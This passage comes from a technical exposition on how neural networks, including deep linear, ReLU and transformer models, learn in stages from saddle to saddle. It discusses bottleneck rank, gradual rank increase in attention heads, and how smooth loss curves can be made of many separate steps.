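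In a deep linear network, the fastest escape direction has rank one in every layer, but in a nonlinear network the early layers can have higher rank. The paper's counterexample uses a three-layer network and eight evenly spaced points on a circle, with loss gradients that alternate in sign. The best escape direction with rank one in every layer has speed $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, while a direction that uses four first-layer neurons and has rank two in that layer has speed 0.5. With the length of the weight vector held fixed, gradient descent was more likely to find a direction faster than 0.41 in wider networks.

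Ordinary rank may therefore be the wrong way to count components. The paper proposes the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the network could pass all its information. For example, a function that adds up the absolute values of 100 inputs and computes ten outputs from the sum has bottleneck rank 1, although no linear map of rank one can reproduce it.

Everything beyond the first escape direction is conjecture. The paper states four hypotheses:

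- Gradient descent finds the optimal escape direction if the network is wide enough. In the worst case this could take exponentially many neurons, since finding the direction is NP-hard even for shallow networks.
- Only a limited number of early layers have a rank above one, and the later ones are exactly rank one.
- Layers that are nearly rank one remain so until the next saddle. In linear networks balance guarantees this, but ReLU layers satisfy only a weaker form of balance.
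- Training visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank and stops at the lowest rank that fits the data.

The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four. In linear networks, a smaller initialisation is enough to separate the phases, but the paper suggests that ReLU networks may need both a small initialisation and many layers.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, reduce the number of layers that have to grow. Zhang and colleagues compared four-layer linear and ReLU networks without skip connections and with connections around one or two layers. All learned in phases, but the networks with more skipped layers learned faster. The skipped layers could stay near zero, so the network behaved as if it had three or two layers. If the earlier leakage formulas apply to such networks, the relevant $N$ is the number of layers that must grow.

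### Gradual rank increase in transformers

Transformers have a softmax, several interacting heads and skip connections throughout. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved the first result on incremental learning for transformers in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. In each attention head, the query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and they act only through the product $W_KW_Q^\top$. The value and output matrices determine what the head passes on, and they act only through $W_VW_O^\top$. Each product resembles a two-layer linear network, although the rest of the transformer is nonlinear.

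The proof simplifies the heads by making all four matrices diagonal and training only these matrices. The whole network then has the form

$$f(x)=h(x;\,u\odot v),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $h$ can be any sufficiently smooth function. If the entries of $u$ and $v$ start at size $\alpha$, gradient flow proceeds in stages as $\alpha\to0$. Each stage consists of a plateau of length proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and a drop whose length does not depend on $\alpha$. At most one new entry of $u\odot v$ becomes non-negligible per stage, so at most one product in one head gains at most one rank.

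The accumulated-gradient rule from two-layer diagonal networks also determines which entry becomes active next here, but $h$ need not be linear. To allow for a nonlinear $h$, the theorem assumes that no two entries become active at the same moment, that each stopping point is a strict local minimum for the entries already active, and that small disturbances do not change where a stage ends. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the last two assumptions in a model with one diagonal head, where the stages were already partly visible at $\alpha=0.01$.

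Ordinary transformers violate most of these conditions. Their matrices are not diagonal, so their singular vectors can rotate. Their starting weights are not tiny, and they train with Adam (an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight) instead of gradient flow. The theorem also excludes ReLU, which is not smooth, and it does not apply to the usual cross-entropy loss without regularisation, because the weights may grow forever.

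Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore dropped the simplifications and trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Because the initial weights had high rank, they measured the stable rank of each product's change from its starting value. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so singular values of 3, 2 and 1 give $14/9\approx1.56$. The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training and ended low compared with the spectrum of the initial weights.

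A gradual rise in stable rank is weaker evidence than separate phases, because a one-layer linear model, which has no plateaus, can also produce it. If the target is the 2×2 identity matrix and the two inputs are uncorrelated with variances 2 and 1, training from zero gives singular values $1-e^{-2t}$ and $1-e^{-t}$. Both begin to grow immediately, yet the stable rank rises from 1.25 at the start to 1.53 at time 1 and approaches 2.

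Comparing starting scales is more informative. In a six-layer vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Boix-Adserà and colleagues multiplied all the initial weights except the patch-embedding weights by different factors. The eigenvalues of the change grew incrementally at every scale, including the default. At smaller scales, the incremental growth was clearer and the final stable rank was lower. The theory predicts this dependence on scale, whereas the one-layer model gives no reason to expect it.

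### Attention heads that first learn the same pattern

A more direct test compares the network with simpler predictors during training. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) designed a task for this in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. Each token (a symbol in a sequence) depends on the previous twelve, which form three groups of four positions. Each group influences the next token through its own matrix, and the matrices differ in strength by a constant factor $m$. A transformer with one layer and three heads can solve the task if each head attends to one group.

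The three heads began with uniform attention, then all concentrated on the most important group. Later one head moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and finally each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues describe this as a change from competition to cooperation.

They also trained transformers that could use only the last four, eight or twelve positions. During training, the full model's predictions came close to those of the four-position model, then the eight-position model, then the twelve-position model, moving away from each of the first two before approaching the next. This is much better evidence of phases than a rank curve, because the network passes near each simpler solution and then leaves it. The stages still appeared when the researchers removed layer normalisation and skip connections, changed the optimiser or let the groups overlap.

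The strength factor $m$ works like the gaps between singular values. With $m=1.5$ the model learned in three clear stages, and with $m=1.3$ the three stages were more intertwined. When the patterns were equally important ($m=1$), the model learned in only two stages, first one pattern selected by chance and then the other two together. The number of stages can therefore underestimate the number of patterns learned. On this task, softmax attention fell between a linear network, which would have learned all three patterns at once, and Zhang and colleagues' linear attention, which kept its later plateaus when the strengths were equal.

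Learning a new pattern also changes the heads that keep the first one. After the first stage, each of the three heads supplies one third of the first pattern's effect. When one head switches to a new pattern, the other two must supply half each, and when a second switches, the last must supply all of it. While a switching head still attends partly to the first group, it also adds unwanted information from that group, which the value matrices of the remaining heads cancel. The weights of individual heads therefore undergo component shift, even though the total effect of the first pattern hardly needs to change.

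Yüksel and colleagues prove parts of this for a simplified regression task with uncorrelated inputs, patterns of distinct strength, and attention that depends only on position. Identical heads that start with a preference for the strongest pattern all converge to it. Heads that differ by at most a small $\varepsilon$ stay close to the path of identical heads for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. A further theorem shows that a head that departs from this path learns the second pattern if its starting point meets certain conditions, under the approximation that the other heads adjust much faster. The theorems cover the stages separately and do not prove that the end of one stage satisfies the starting conditions of the next. The same kind of gap remains for deep linear networks.

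The number of stages also depended on the amount of data. Below certain dataset sizes, the model with the best validation loss had completed fewer stages and behaved like a predictor that uses only the most important positions. With 600 samples, attention stayed on the first two groups, with almost none on the third, even when training continued until the model fitted noise. Early stopping thus selected a simpler model, as it did in the noisy matrix problems.

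### Are standard initialisations small enough?

By the standards of the linear theory, initial weights usually aren't small. In the two-layer networks of the previous section, a common default initialisation puts the threshold for lazy behaviour at about 1, whatever the width. Attention matrices start at a similar size. The vision transformer above had key matrices with 512 rows and 128 columns. If each entry has variance 1/512, their singular values range from about 0.5 to 1.5, far from zero.

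Yet the default vision transformer showed some incremental growth, and Yüksel and colleagues found their stages in a nearly standard architecture. One reason may be that it matters more for the initial weights to be close to an invariant manifold than close to zero. Two heads with equal weights lie on such a manifold, however large the weights are. In their regression model, the heads start with nearly uniform attention and small value matrices, so they behave almost identically, and the small differences between them determine how long the shared phase lasts. Reducing these differences from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the guaranteed length of this phase. If the heads are exactly equal, they learn only the first pattern.

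Large independent random weights are almost never close to a manifold of low effective width, so Zhang and colleagues expect no clear saddle-to-saddle learning from such starts. At intermediate scales, their networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but with weaker plateaus. Ordinary training most likely looks similar, with an order but no clean separation between phases, like Run B in the first section. The transformers in these studies are tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how cleanly phases separate in those models.

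### Smooth loss curves made of many steps

The loss curves of large models often look smooth, but individual components may still be learned in steps. The next table is calculated from the logistic formula for a fully observed two-layer linear model that starts at $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and has targets 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The rise is the time a component takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its target.

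| Component | Half-way time | Length of rise | Gap to the next | Share of remaining loss it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.9 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 61% |
| 3rd | 19 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 28% |
| 10th | 58 | 22 | 5.2 | 9.5% |
| 30th | 156 | 66 | 4.7 | 3.3% |

The first two drops in the loss are easy to see. From the third component on, each rise lasts longer than the gap before the next one, and by the thirtieth, about 14 new components pass their half-way points during a single rise. Each component still follows an S-shaped curve, but the total loss falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to $1/t$. With a smaller initialisation, a few more steps would be visible before the curve became smooth.

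Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solve a model of this kind for a task made of many separate skills. Each skill is to compute whether a particular small set of bits contains an odd number of ones. They represent each skill by its own function and derive formulas showing that single skills can appear suddenly while the total loss declines smoothly with training time, data and model size.

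A smooth loss curve can arise with or without hidden steps. In the lazy regime, components also improve at different speeds, and their sum can follow the same kind of curve even though none of them plateaus first. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to split the loss into parts and track each one.

In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) traced separate learning curves for many syntactic phenomena, using small language models they trained themselves and larger models from the openly available Pythia family. Many of the curves followed the usual power law, but others had different shapes. A single grammatical phenomenon may combine many smaller skills, so a smooth curve for one phenomenon doesn't settle whether the model learns in phases. The restricted transformers of Yüksel and colleagues avoid this problem because each one defines in advance what the network should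 be able to do at a given stage. For natural text, researchers would first have to find such intermediate predictors.
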